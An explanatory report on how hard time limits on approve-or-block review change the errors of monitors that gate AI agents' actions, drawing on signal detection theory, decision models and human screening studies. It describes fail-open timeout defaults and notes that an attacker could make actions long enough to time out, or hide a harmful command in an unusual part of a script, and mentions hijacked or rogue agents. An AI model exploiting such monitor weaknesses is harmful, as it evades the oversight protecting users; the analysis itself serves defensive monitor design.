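# How hard time limits on review change the errors of automated AI oversight

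## What a time limit does to an approve-or-block decision

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending email, editing files, running commands or making payments. Some of these actions can do damage, so developers may place a monitor between the agent and the systems it works on. The monitor can be a person, an ordinary program or another language model. The agent proposes an action and waits for the monitor to approve or block it. Because waiting delays the agent's work, some systems set a hard time limit, after which a verdict no longer counts.

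A monitor makes an error when it blocks a harmless action (a false positive) or lets a dangerous one through (a false negative, or miss). A time limit can change how often each error happens, and the two rates don't always move in the same direction.

Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building business agents, has a simple version of this arrangement. A company can connect its agents to an outside threat-detection service. Before using a tool, an agent sends the service the recent conversation, the outputs of earlier tools, and the proposed tool and inputs. In Microsoft's sample exchange for developers, a user asks for an email to a customer, the agent's draft blind-copies an address at "evil.com", and the service replies with an instruction to block. If the service doesn't reply in less than 1,000 milliseconds, the agent goes ahead as if the answer had been "allow".

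Live checks have to be fast because they are meant to prevent harm rather than find it afterwards. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for them to the stakes of an action, how easily it can be undone, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. Its examples of irreversible actions are payments, deletions and sent messages. A monitor that reads the logs the next morning can still find a fraudulent payment, but by then the money has gone. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors on the records of finished sessions, looking for agents that an attacker's planted instructions had redirected. Recall, the share of dangerous cases that a detector catches, therefore counts hijacks identified after the event, and a detector could reach 90% recall in such an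 audit without having prevented any harm.

A check that has to come first also adds its own running time to every request. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Uber that reads each customer's request before the agent sees it and each reply before the customer does. Since both checks can block, neither can run alongside the agent, and the engineers wanted a verdict in under 100 milliseconds. That limit affected the filter's errors before any review ran late, because it restricted which model Uber could use. It ruled out a model with a median time of 150 milliseconds that wrongly approved 7% of adversarial requests. The model Uber deployed had a median time of 95 milliseconds and wrongly approved 15%, though it also approved slightly more legitimate requests (99% to 100%, against 96% to 99%). Slower models were not always more accurate, as another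 candidate took 170 milliseconds and rejected between 7% and 15% of legitimate requests.

### Two errors and one threshold

Every review ends in one of four ways. The monitor blocks a dangerous action (a hit), allows a dangerous action (a miss), blocks a harmless action (a false positive) or allows a harmless action (a correct approval). The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor blocks, and it equals one minus the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks.

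Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology since the 1960s, explains how these rates hang together. Suppose that each proposed action gives the monitor some amount of evidence of danger, which a single number can represent. Harmless actions scatter around a low value and dangerous ones around a higher value, and the two groups overlap. The monitor blocks whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Two quantities then describe it completely. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, which assume that both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

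d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. If a "hit" is a dangerous action that the monitor blocks, a positive c means the monitor requires a lot of evidence before blocking, and a negative c means it blocks readily.

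If d′ stays fixed while the threshold moves from strict to lenient, the hit rate and false-positive rate trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. Along this curve, blocking more reduces misses but increases false positives. Reducing both errors at once requires a larger d′, which moves the monitor to a higher curve.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make. Dong and colleagues compared two small language models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. By adding a fixed direction to the internal activity of one Mistral model, the researchers also moved its criterion c from +0.39 to −0.13 and raised its rate of tool calls from 37% to 55%, while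 its accuracy changed by only about three points.

Monitors show the same pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They varied the written account of the assistant's supposed checking. When the reviews on display were not labelled by restaurant, going from no account to a detailed walkthrough raised the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected from 39% to 60%, and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The models had become more suspicious (c moved from −0.94 to −1.59) but no worse at telling good recommendations from bad (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66). The models caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations throughout, and z changes steeply so close to 100%, so these estimates of d′ are rather loose, but the rise in false positives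 does not depend on them.

### Three effects of a limit

A deadline can act on sensitivity, on the criterion, or on neither, by replacing the verdict altogether.

The familiar effect of a time limit is lower sensitivity. Heitz (2014) concludes from a century of experiments, in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, that people's faster answers rest on less accumulated evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task and lists too little presentation time among the factors that impede detection. A program under a deadline may lose evidence in other ways, because its designers may choose a smaller model, show it less of the conversation, or have it answer without writing out any reasoning. Each of these changes may make harmless and dangerous actions look more alike to the monitor. If so, d′ drops, and no choice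 of threshold can restore both error rates.

To keep its total penalty low, a monitor should block an action when the odds that it is dangerous exceed the penalty for a wrongful block divided by the penalty for a miss. If the penalty for a miss rises, this criterion falls, and the monitor should block on weaker evidence.

Heitz describes how the psychologist Paul Fitts paid participants by a points system in which a fast, correct answer always earned one point. When Fitts rewarded speed, a correct but slow answer lost half a point and a fast mistake lost only a tenth. When he rewarded accuracy, he swapped those two penalties. Rewarding speed this way makes people stop gathering evidence sooner, which by itself lowers sensitivity (d′) and leaves the criterion (c) unchanged. The criterion shifts when there is more pressure against one verdict than the other. A reviewer who is held responsible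 for every dangerous action still pending at the deadline, but never for a wrongful block, has good reason to block whenever in doubt. A reviewer whose manager complains about stalled agents has reason to approve.

The remaining effect occurs when the limit passes without a verdict. The system then applies a timeout default, a response someone chose in advance, without judging the action. It fails closed if the default is to block and fails open if the default is to allow. The same choice comes up in ordinary software. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, gives outside checks ten seconds by default and then applies a preset failure policy to the request, according to its documentation page *Dynamic Admission Control*.

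Security engineers tend to distrust failing open, which MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines as falling back, on an error, to a state less secure than other available options. According to MITRE, designers do this because they want the product to "fail functional", which keeps down the cost of administration and support. Copilot Studio fails open by default. Microsoft's setup instructions say that it allows an action when the outside service is late or returns an error, unless an administrator chooses to block instead. Copilot Studio also keeps detailed audit logs of its exchanges with the service, so an administrator may learn later of an action that went through.

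Some designs also apply the fail-closed rule when a verdict arrives in time but is too uncertain. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes an architecture in which the monitor returns a safety score and a measure of its own uncertainty. In the paper's example policy, a confident "unsafe" blocks the action and a confident "safe" allows it, perhaps with an audit later. If the uncertainty is too high, the action does not run and the case goes into a queue for verification. This is safer than guessing, but the agent may wait far longer than the original time limit.

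### A worked example

A monitor with a d′ of 3 and a threshold that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions misses 25% of dangerous ones. The formula for d′ gives z(hit rate) = 3 − 2.33 = 0.67, which corresponds to a hit rate of 75%.

Now impose a limit that cuts d′ to 2. What happens next depends on where the threshold goes:

- If the operator insists on 1% false positives, z(hit rate) becomes 2 − 2.33 = −0.33. The hit rate falls to 37% and misses rise to about 63%.
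- If the operator insists on 25% misses, z(false-positive rate) becomes 0.67 − 2 = −1.33, and false positives rise to about 9%.
- If c stays at its old value of 0.83, both errors get worse, with misses at about 43% and false positives at 3.4%.

The loss of evidence is the same in all three cases, but a study that reported only one of the two error rates could make that loss look severe or hide it.

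A drop in d′ from 3 to 2 is within the range of real monitors. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly released prompt that has a language model review an agent's actions, on recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of benign ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.0. With a compressed version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% and 17.3%, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. The gap came from the choice of model, not a deadline, but a deadline can force a switch to a weaker model.

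Timeouts can change the error rates without changing the monitor's skill. If the earlier monitor with a d′ of 3 fails to finish a random 10% of its reviews, the other 90% keep their original error rates. A system that fails closed blocks the unfinished cases, so false positives rise to 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9% and misses fall to 0.9 × 25% = 22.5%. A system that fails open approves them, so false positives fall to 0.9% and misses rise to 0.9 × 25% + 10% = 32.5%. In both cases, d′ computed from the final outcomes would be lower, which might lead someone to look for a better model when a faster server would fix the problem.

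The assumption that timeouts are random is also generous. Long or tangled actions probably take longer to review, and an attacker who knows that the system fails open has an incentive to make them even longer. If half of the dangerous actions timed out, rather than a tenth, a system that fails open would miss 62.5% of them, about as many as the monitor misses after losing one unit of d′ with its false-positive rate held at 1%.

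### What the rates mean when danger is rare

The two error rates are percentages of very different totals, so similar rates can mean very different numbers of errors. The table gives the expected counts for an agent that proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous and 99,900 harmless.

| Situation | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed | Share of blocks that are correct |
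|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, d′ = 3 | 999 | 25 | 7.0% |
| d′ = 2, false positives held at 1% | 999 | 63 | 3.6% |
| d′ = 2, misses held at 25% | about 9,200 | 25 | 0.8% |
| d′ = 3, 10% time out, fail closed | 10,889 | 22.5 | 0.7% |
| d′ = 3, 10% time out, fail open | 899 | 32.5 | 7.0% |

Even the unhurried monitor is wrong in 93% of its blocks. The last column is what statisticians call precision, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. Abbasi and colleagues write it as follows, with π for the base rate:

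precision = π × hit rate / [π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

One of their trained detectors caught 77.1% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. At 0.1%, the base rate in the table, precision fell to 0.004. Published tests seldom use attack rates this low. In the eleven evaluations that the researchers audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test cases. Precision also depended on the type of harmless session. At the 2% attack rate, it was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were deliberately hard to tell from attacks.

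Much better monitors have the same problem. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go rogue, reports a language-model judge with 95.4% recall and 5.6% false positives. About 60% of its alerts are correct on the test set, where 8.1% of cases are rogue. If only 0.1% of cases were rogue, the formula gives fewer than 2% correct at the same recall and false-positive rate. A false alert takes up an analyst's time in an audit, but at a gate it stops legitimate work.

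Base rates also change how the two timeout defaults compare. In the example, 10,000 reviews run out of time, covering about 9,990 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones. Failing closed blocks them all, whatever the evidence about each action. That is 999 harmless actions stopped for every dangerous one, compared with about 13 under the monitor's own verdicts. On these numbers, failing closed does less total damage than failing open only if a miss is more than 999 times as damaging as a wrongful block. That may well be true for an agent that can wire money or delete a database, but it almost certainly isn't for one that drafts meeting notes. The threshold would be lower if the actions whose reviews time out were dangerous more often than average.

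An operator can use the same reasoning to choose a threshold after a loss of evidence. The original setting, with 1% false positives at a d′ of 3, minimizes expected harm if a miss is about 84 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If d′ falls to 2 and that ratio stays the same, the best setting has about 1.3% false positives and 59% misses. Nearly all of the harm from the deadline then comes from allowing dangerous actions. Users see only the blocks, so they would have little reason to notice the change.

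## People answering against a deadline in the laboratory

How much sensitivity a reviewer loses under a time limit depends on how quickly useful evidence comes in. Psychologists have studied this most closely in people choosing between two simple answers. In a common version of the task, most of the dots on a screen move at random, but some drift together to the left or the right, and a person has to say which way. A longer look helps because one glance is seldom enough. The experimenter knows the right answer on every trial and can vary the time allowed.

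### Adding up noisy evidence

The usual explanation of such choices comes from statistics. Heitz traces it to Alan Turing, Abraham Wald and others, who independently showed the benefit of sampling evidence one piece at a time. For example, an inspector deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods tests one item, works out how much more likely the result would be from a bad batch than from a good one, and multiplies a running product by that ratio. The inspector rejects the batch if the product is high enough, accepts it if the product is low enough, and otherwise tests another item. This procedure is called the sequential probability ratio test, and no other method with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average.

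Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and making the samples very small and frequent turns the running total into a jittery continuous line. The result is the drift-diffusion model, which Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, use as their standard for two-way choices. The evidence x starts at zero and changes from moment to moment by

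dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, s is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random fluctuation. The person gives one answer when x reaches an upper bound, +a, and the other when it reaches a lower bound, −a. If the upper bound stands for the correct answer, x tends to climb towards it, but noise sometimes carries x to the wrong bound first. The model gives simple formulas for how often this happens and how long a decision takes:

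error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

With v, s and a all set to 1, the person is wrong 11.9% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving the bound, a, cuts the average time to 0.23 but raises the error rate to 26.9%.

An experimenter can also take away the choice of when to stop and demand an answer at a fixed time T. The person then picks whichever side x happens to be on. By that time x has an average value of vT and a standard deviation of s√T, so

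accuracy = Φ(v√T/s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the reverse of the z used earlier. When the other answer is correct, the average is −vT. The two kinds of case therefore lie 2vT apart, and dividing by the spread gives the sensitivity:

d′ = 2v√T/s

The signal grows in proportion to time and the noise grows with the square root of time, so d′ also grows with the square root of time. A reviewer's d′ would fall from 3 to 2 if the limit left four ninths of the original time, and to 1.5 if it left a quarter.

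Requiring every answer at the same moment also uses time inefficiently. With v and s still at 1, a person who must always answer at 0.76 units is wrong 19.1% of the time, compared with 11.9% for a person who averages 0.76 units but chooses when to stop. The fixed time would have to be 1.39 units to match that lower error rate. People who choose when to stop can answer quickly when the evidence clearly favors one answer and take longer on unclear cases. If the same holds for a reviewer of AI actions, a limit on each review increases errors more than an equal limit on the average review time.

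### When extra time stops helping

According to the square-root formula, d′ keeps rising for as long as the person keeps looking. Real performance levels off. Researchers usually measure this with the response-signal method, in which a tone tells the person to answer at once. They vary the delay before the tone and discard answers that fall outside a short window after it, of 300 milliseconds or less. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives the equation that researchers generally fit to the results:

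d′(t) = λ[1 − e^(−β(t−δ))] for t > δ, and 0 otherwise

Before the time δ, people are only guessing. After that, their sensitivity rises towards a ceiling, λ, at a rate set by β. If λ is 3, β is 4 per second and δ is 0.3 seconds, sensitivity is almost exactly 3 after two seconds, 2.8 after one second and 1.65 after half a second. Halving the time from two seconds to one reduces sensitivity only slightly, but halving it again reduces it by about two fifths.

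The drift-diffusion model needs adjustment to produce a ceiling. One option is to let old evidence leak away, so x settles around a fixed value instead of growing forever. Another is to let the drift vary between trials, so that some displays carry almost no signal, or point the wrong way, however long the person looks.

Accuracy levels off once people have enough time, so an untimed test can miss differences that matter under a deadline. Heitz describes an experiment he ran with Engle on people with high and low working-memory capacity. Participants had to name the middle letter in a row, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds, while the letters around it sometimes pointed to the other answer. On those conflicting trials, both groups were near chance at the fastest speeds and reached about the same accuracy when they had enough time, but the high-capacity group improved faster in between.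 Two monitors with equal scores in an untimed evaluation could likewise differ under a time limit.

A simpler explanation for why accuracy falls under pressure is that people guess on some trials and decide normally on the rest. The psychologist John Yellott's results on an easy colour task fitted this explanation well. But when Swensson had people compare shapes, a harder task, and excluded the likely guesses, accuracy still varied with response time. Heitz concludes that guessing can't explain the whole effect, although people can guess when a deadline is tight enough.

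### The best policy before a deadline

With a deadline, unlike a tone, the person can answer at any moment beforehand and has to decide how long to keep looking. Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out the best way to make this decision. In their model, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, a small amount c for each unit of time, and d for missing the deadline. The deadline can be uncertain because it varies or because the person's sense of time is imperfect.

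At each step the person holds some probability p that the first of the two answers is right. Answering now has an expected loss of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Waiting adds a penalty c and risks hitting the deadline, but the next piece of evidence may improve the answer. The best policy is to wait only while waiting has the lower expected loss. Frazier and Yu proved that the values of p at which the person should wait form a single interval, which never widens as time passes and eventually disappears when its two bounds meet. Without a deadline the bounds would stay fixed, as in Wald's test.

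Waiting for more evidence helps less as the deadline nears. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, each observation favors the correct answer only 55% of the time. A person who is 60% sure and has time for only one more observation gains nothing by waiting for it, because even a contrary one would leave the same answer slightly ahead. It could change the answer only for someone who is less than 55% sure. With dozens of observations still to come, a person who is 60% sure would do well to wait.

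Late answers therefore rest on less net evidence. The person has looked for longer, but the hints have mostly cancelled out, and the approaching deadline makes it sensible to answer on the small difference that remains. These late cases tend to be ambiguous. In the simulations, accuracy at each response time closely followed the falling bounds.

The simulations also showed that the fall should begin earlier when the deadline is shorter or more uncertain. Uncertainty has this effect because the danger of running out of time starts sooner. A higher penalty for lateness also moves the fall earlier, but only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty, so a very large increase in the penalty moves the bounds by a moderate amount.

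The proof requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least as large as the expected penalty for a blind guess, which is half the penalty for an error. If it is smaller, an undecided person may prefer to let the time run out, and the range of beliefs at which waiting makes sense can widen over time. Frazier and Yu thought this case unusual, but it seems less so for a reviewer whose system applies a default at timeout, especially if nobody holds the reviewer responsible for what the default does. Under a deadline, such a reviewer might let the hard cases expire rather than give hasty verdicts.

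### What people do

Karşılar, Simen and colleagues tested these predictions with the moving-dot task in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (2014). They analysed data from ten people, who each did eight daily sessions of about an hour. The first two sessions had no deadline. The next four mixed blocks with an 800-millisecond deadline, blocks with a 1,000-millisecond deadline, and a block with no deadline. In the last two, people tried to reproduce the length of an interval by holding down a key, which measured how uncertain their sense of time was. Correct answers earned about one cent. Errors and late answers earned nothing, and late answers also set off a buzzer.

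The deadlines changed behaviour. Overall accuracy was 90% under both deadlines, compared with 93% in the blocks without a deadline in the same sessions. People missed the shorter deadline on 1.7% of trials and the longer one on 0.4%. When they had no deadline, 9.1% of their answers would have been too late for the shorter one and 3.3% for the longer one.

The bounds, however, did not seem to fall as predicted. If people had lowered them completely, their last-moment answers should have been close to chance. In the final 50 milliseconds, accuracy was still 78% under the shorter deadline and 76% under the longer one, though only four people had enough answers to count toward the 76%. Accuracy declined slightly with time under the shorter deadline and showed no reliable decline under the longer one. It also did not start to decline earlier in people with a poorer sense of time. Where the researchers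 found any relationship, it was mostly in the opposite direction.

Even the slight decline in accuracy with response time is weak evidence for falling bounds. Karşılar and colleagues simulated people whose bounds stay constant during a trial but whose drift varies between trials. Accuracy also falls with response time in these simulations, because slow answers come disproportionately from trials with weak evidence.

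It is harder to say how far this is from optimal. The decline was much shallower than the best policy requires, but coin-flip accuracy at the deadline is a slightly unfair standard, since accuracy never fell quite that low in the researchers' simulations of near-optimal falling bounds. People also had little to gain from last-moment guesses, since guessing on every trial they missed under the shorter deadline would have added less than one correct answer per hundred trials. The researchers suggest that people may dislike errors more than missed trials, or that a decision of under a second is too short to adjust the bounds. They also recommend that later experiments add an explicit penalty for lateness.

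In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis, 2016), 21 participants judged moving dots at a difficulty set for each person. In one condition they had unlimited time, and they gained money for correct answers and lost it for errors. In the other they had 1.4 seconds, and a late answer cost ten times as much as a wrong one.

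This deadline had a far larger effect. Median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds, and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.8%. Assuming people favoured neither direction, d′ fell from about 2.2 to 1.5. The median person missed only 0.14% of deadlines, whereas 38.8% of answers in the free condition took longer than 1.4 seconds.

Accuracy also fell steeply as the deadline approached, reaching an estimated 50.4%, or chance, at the deadline itself. A model in which the required evidence declined over time fitted the data considerably better than one with constant bounds, which could not produce such a steep fall without also producing many more missed deadlines. A second group of 23 people showed the same steep fall, even when the researchers compared only trials matched for pupil size, a common measure of arousal.

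The deadline lowered accuracy even before the last moments. At the response times where people were most accurate, they were right 84.3% of the time under the deadline and 89.8% without it. Murphy and colleagues infer that people under the deadline required less evidence from the start, and still less as time ran out. Half of the answers came in the first half of the allowed time, so the limit affected many decisions that were never in danger of being late.

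In recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, preparation for the chosen response reached about the same level at the moment of answering with and without the deadline. Under the deadline, preparation was already higher before the dots appeared, and preparation for the rejected answer was further along when people responded. The researchers interpret this as an urgency signal that pushes preparation for both answers towards a fixed bound, regardless of the evidence. As *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions* notes, adding urgency to the evidence under a fixed bound is mathematically equivalent to lowering the bound, so this interpretation fits Frazier and Yu's theory.

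The participants still fell short of the best policy. For this task, urgency should have stayed flat at first and then risen steeply near the deadline, but the participants' urgency rose in almost a straight line. The best straight-line policy was much closer to what they did, so the shortfall may reflect a limit on how sharply people can change their standards within a second or so.

Three differences between the experiments could explain why only one found falling bounds. The most obvious is the tenfold penalty, but Murphy and colleagues also used a harder task and a deadline that was much tighter relative to how long people naturally took. Comparing the two experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

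People don't seem to need a large explicit penalty to adjust to a deadline. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) had four people judge moving dots over 40 sessions. In 20 of these, without telling the participants, the researchers cancelled some trials if the person had not answered by a hidden time that varied at random. They set the times so that about 10% of trials would be cancelled if people carried on as before. People became faster and less accurate. Even before the change, their bounds (the amount of evidence they required before answering) fell as a trial went on, which makes sense when trials vary widely in difficulty and people can't tell in advance which are hard. After the change, the bounds fell more steeply. Each person's policy was close to optimal, though its exact shape varied. Four people is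 a very small group, but each completed thousands of trials.

Missing answers complicate all such evidence because researchers often drop the trials on which people ran out of time. In *The perils of omitting omissions when modeling evidence accumulation*, Leng, Fengler and colleagues (2026) simulated data with constant bounds, imposed a deadline, discarded the late trials and fitted a model that allowed the bounds to fall. When about 5% of trials were late, the fitted bounds fell even though the true bounds were constant. At about 1% the problem was slight. Murphy and colleagues' participants missed far fewer than that, and Kira and colleagues based their main analysis on trials without a deadline, so this error probably does not explain either result.

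In the same simulations, dropping the late trials made the simulated decision-maker appear to gather evidence faster than it did and to require less of it, because the slow trials, which are often the hard ones, were missing from the data. Evaluating a monitor only on its on-time verdicts could mislead in the same way.

### From moving dots to gatekeeping

These experiments show that a deadline reduces accuracy, and they suggest that accuracy can start to fall long before time runs out. They don't show whether a gatekeeper will err by blocking harmless actions or by allowing dangerous ones. In the dot task, left and right are equally likely and the two possible mistakes are equally serious, but neither is true when the choice is between harmless and dangerous actions.

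The model can represent a lean towards one answer by starting the evidence closer to that answer's bound. Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, describe this starting point as a bias from a person's prior expectations. If the evidence starts a distance b towards approval and the answer comes at a fixed time T, the criterion is c = b/(s√T). Cutting the time to a quarter therefore doubles c and halves d′. The reviewer's initial lean is the same, but less evidence has accumulated to outweigh it.

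A shorter deadline can make misses and false positives grow very unevenly. A reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and a lean towards approving (c) of 0.5 misses 16% of dangerous actions and blocks 2.3% of harmless ones. With a quarter of the time, d′ is 1.5 and c is 1, so misses rise to 60% but false positives rise only to 4%. For a reviewer with an equal lean towards blocking, false positives would instead rise from 16% to 60%. These two reviewers would look the same in a symmetric experiment. Screening studies, where one answer means "threat" or "mismatch", are better suited to telling them apart.

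The dot task is also much faster than most reviews of an agent's actions. To judge whether a command will delete the wrong files, a reviewer has to read, remember and perhaps look something up. The useful evidence is spread unevenly, and one line can matter more than everything before it. If the reviewer needs most of the time to find that line, a slightly shorter limit could do far more harm than the square-root formula predicts.

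The comparison is even looser for language models. Bogacz and colleagues list three assumptions that models of two-way choice typically make: evidence adds up over time, it fluctuates at random, and the decision comes when one side has enough evidence. A language model that gives an immediate verdict receives the whole description of an action at once, so waiting brings it no new evidence. If it writes out its reasoning first, it is mostly reworking the same material, so another paragraph does not provide an independent sample the way another moment of watching moving dots does. If the system cuts the model off in the middle of its reasoning, the model may not have produced a verdict at all, whereas a person who hears the tone can report whichever side is ahead.

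## Luggage screeners and face matchers under time pressure

Screening luggage and checking passports are much closer to an AI monitor's work than judging moving dots is. Screeners and passport officers look at a case and either let it pass or stop it, often with a queue waiting. For a luggage screener, a miss means letting a weapon through, and a false positive means sending a harmless bag for a hand search. For a passport officer, a miss means admitting an impostor, and a false positive means turning away an honest traveller.

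Psychologists have studied luggage screening and face matching under time pressure, mostly with students and other untrained volunteers. Misses generally increased more than false positives, but the time limit was not always the cause.

### Searching bags in five or ten seconds

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had 10 seconds per image and the other had 5. The shorter limit is realistic, since *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* puts the average inspection time at busy checkpoints at 3 to 5 seconds. Each person judged 240 images, half of which contained a weapon, a far higher share than at any real checkpoint.

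To track how people searched, the researchers showed each image in full for a fifth of a second and then covered it in grey. People used the mouse to move a small window that revealed about 6% of the image at a time.

Accuracy was 90.4% with the 10-second limit and 83.7% with the 5-second limit. Under the shorter limit, the miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher and the false positive rate 4.0 points higher. Together with the overall averages, these differences imply that the miss rate rose from about 5.7% to 15.1% and the false positive rate from about 13.5% to 17.5%.

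Sensitivity fell from 2.81 in the 10-second group to 1.96 in the 5-second group, and the criterion moved from −0.24 to −0.05. People with 10 seconds leaned towards reporting a weapon, and people with 5 seconds leaned that way much less. Because of this shift in criterion, misses rose more than false positives. If the criterion had stayed at −0.24, the same loss of sensitivity would have produced roughly 11% misses and 23% false positives, and false positives would have risen more.

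Part of this shift may have come from the timeout default. The researchers told participants that an image with no answer in time would count as "no threat", which is a fail-open default. One person in the 5-second group let the time run out on every harmless bag, much like the reviewer in Frazier and Yu's theory who has little to lose by missing the deadline. The published error rates combine timeouts with real answers, so some of the misses may be timeouts.

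### Why an unfinished search misses things

A screener can report a weapon as soon as it comes into view, but can be sure that a bag is harmless only after looking everywhere. Psychologists call this a self-terminating search. A shorter time limit should therefore mainly reduce the time spent on "no threat" answers, and it did. The average time for a correct answer on a harmless bag fell from about 6.5 seconds with the longer limit to 4.0 with the shorter one. For bags with weapons, it fell only from 3.1 to 2.4 seconds.

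People under time pressure moved the viewing window faster, uncovering 14.7% of the image per second compared with 11.3% in the other group, but they still saw less of the harmless bags before approving them. Requiring less evidence as time passes affects both answers, whereas an unfinished search mainly weakens the evidence for approval.

An earlier baggage experiment by Jason McCarley also suggests that people in a hurry miss weapons because they search too little of the image. *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches* (Cambronero-Delgadillo, Körner and colleagues, 2025) reports that people McCarley told to favour speed looked at fewer places, for less time, with larger eye movements between them. They missed more weapons but could still recognise the ones they looked at directly.

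Time pressure also changed which weapons people found. Rieger and colleagues put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people did equally well wherever the weapon was, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 points more accurate when it was in that quarter. Checking the likely places first is a sensible use of limited time, but a smuggler could exploit it by hiding a weapon elsewhere, as could an attacker who hides a harmful command in an unusual part of a long script.

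### Advice from an automated aid

For half of the images, participants also had an automated aid that showed a green or red signal before the image appeared. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in every 60 images. Accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and the aid did not reduce the harm from hurrying. Judging by these figures, misses stayed near 10% while false positives rose from about 13% to 17%, which is consistent with the aid's own tendency to raise false alarms.

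The timing of the advice seems to matter. In Rieger and Manzey (2020), *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people screened luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the aid gave its advice before they inspected the bag, time pressure lowered performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure lowered performance only for people working without the aid. Rieger and Manzey's later *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* tested a highly reliable aid with a simulated medical image. The aid kept time pressure from lowering performance, but people searched less and seemed to follow it without checking thoroughly.

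Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their own. Average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest gain after the 2-second views. When the system was wrong, however, people often gave up correct answers. The system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, too few to tell whether time pressure made this worse.

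People with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone in Hua and colleagues' experiment, in the medical search task and, for the most part, in the 2020 luggage experiments. A hurried person who can overrule a good automated monitor may therefore make its verdicts less accurate.

### Matching faces

In face matching, a person decides whether two photographs show the same individual. At a border, "same person" means approve and "different people" means block.

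Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, paired good portraits with student ID photos taken at least three months earlier. Only about 8% of the pairs showed different people. The time limits were targets for the average time per pair, not hard cut-offs. A gauge showed students whether they were on schedule, so they could spend longer on one pair and catch up on the next.

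In the first experiment, 80 students worked to targets from 10 seconds down to 2. They were worse at telling matching faces from mismatched ones at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10, but their lean towards either answer did not vary reliably with the target. In the second, 60 students worked to targets of 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds, and the researchers told them to speed up if they fell behind. These students leaned towards "same person" at 4 and 2 seconds, but not at 8 or 6. They wrongly accepted 46% of mismatched pairs at the two shortest targets, compared with about 35% at 8 seconds, while their accuracy on matching pairs hardly changed. At a border, this would mean letting in more impostors without turning away noticeably more honest travellers. The percentages are rough because each student saw only four mismatched pairs at each target.

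### When time on the task looks like an effect of the limit

The earlier *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) used easier pairs of photographs, half of them mismatched. Twenty students started with an average of 10 seconds per pair, which shrank to 2 over five blocks. Another 20 started with 2 seconds and ended with 10. Accuracy was lowest at 2 seconds in both groups.

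The bias towards answering "same person" probably grew because people became readier to approve as the session went on. It was reliable only in the last block, which allowed 2 seconds in one group and 10 in the other. A researcher who had tested only one group might have attributed the bias to that group's final time limit, whether short or long.

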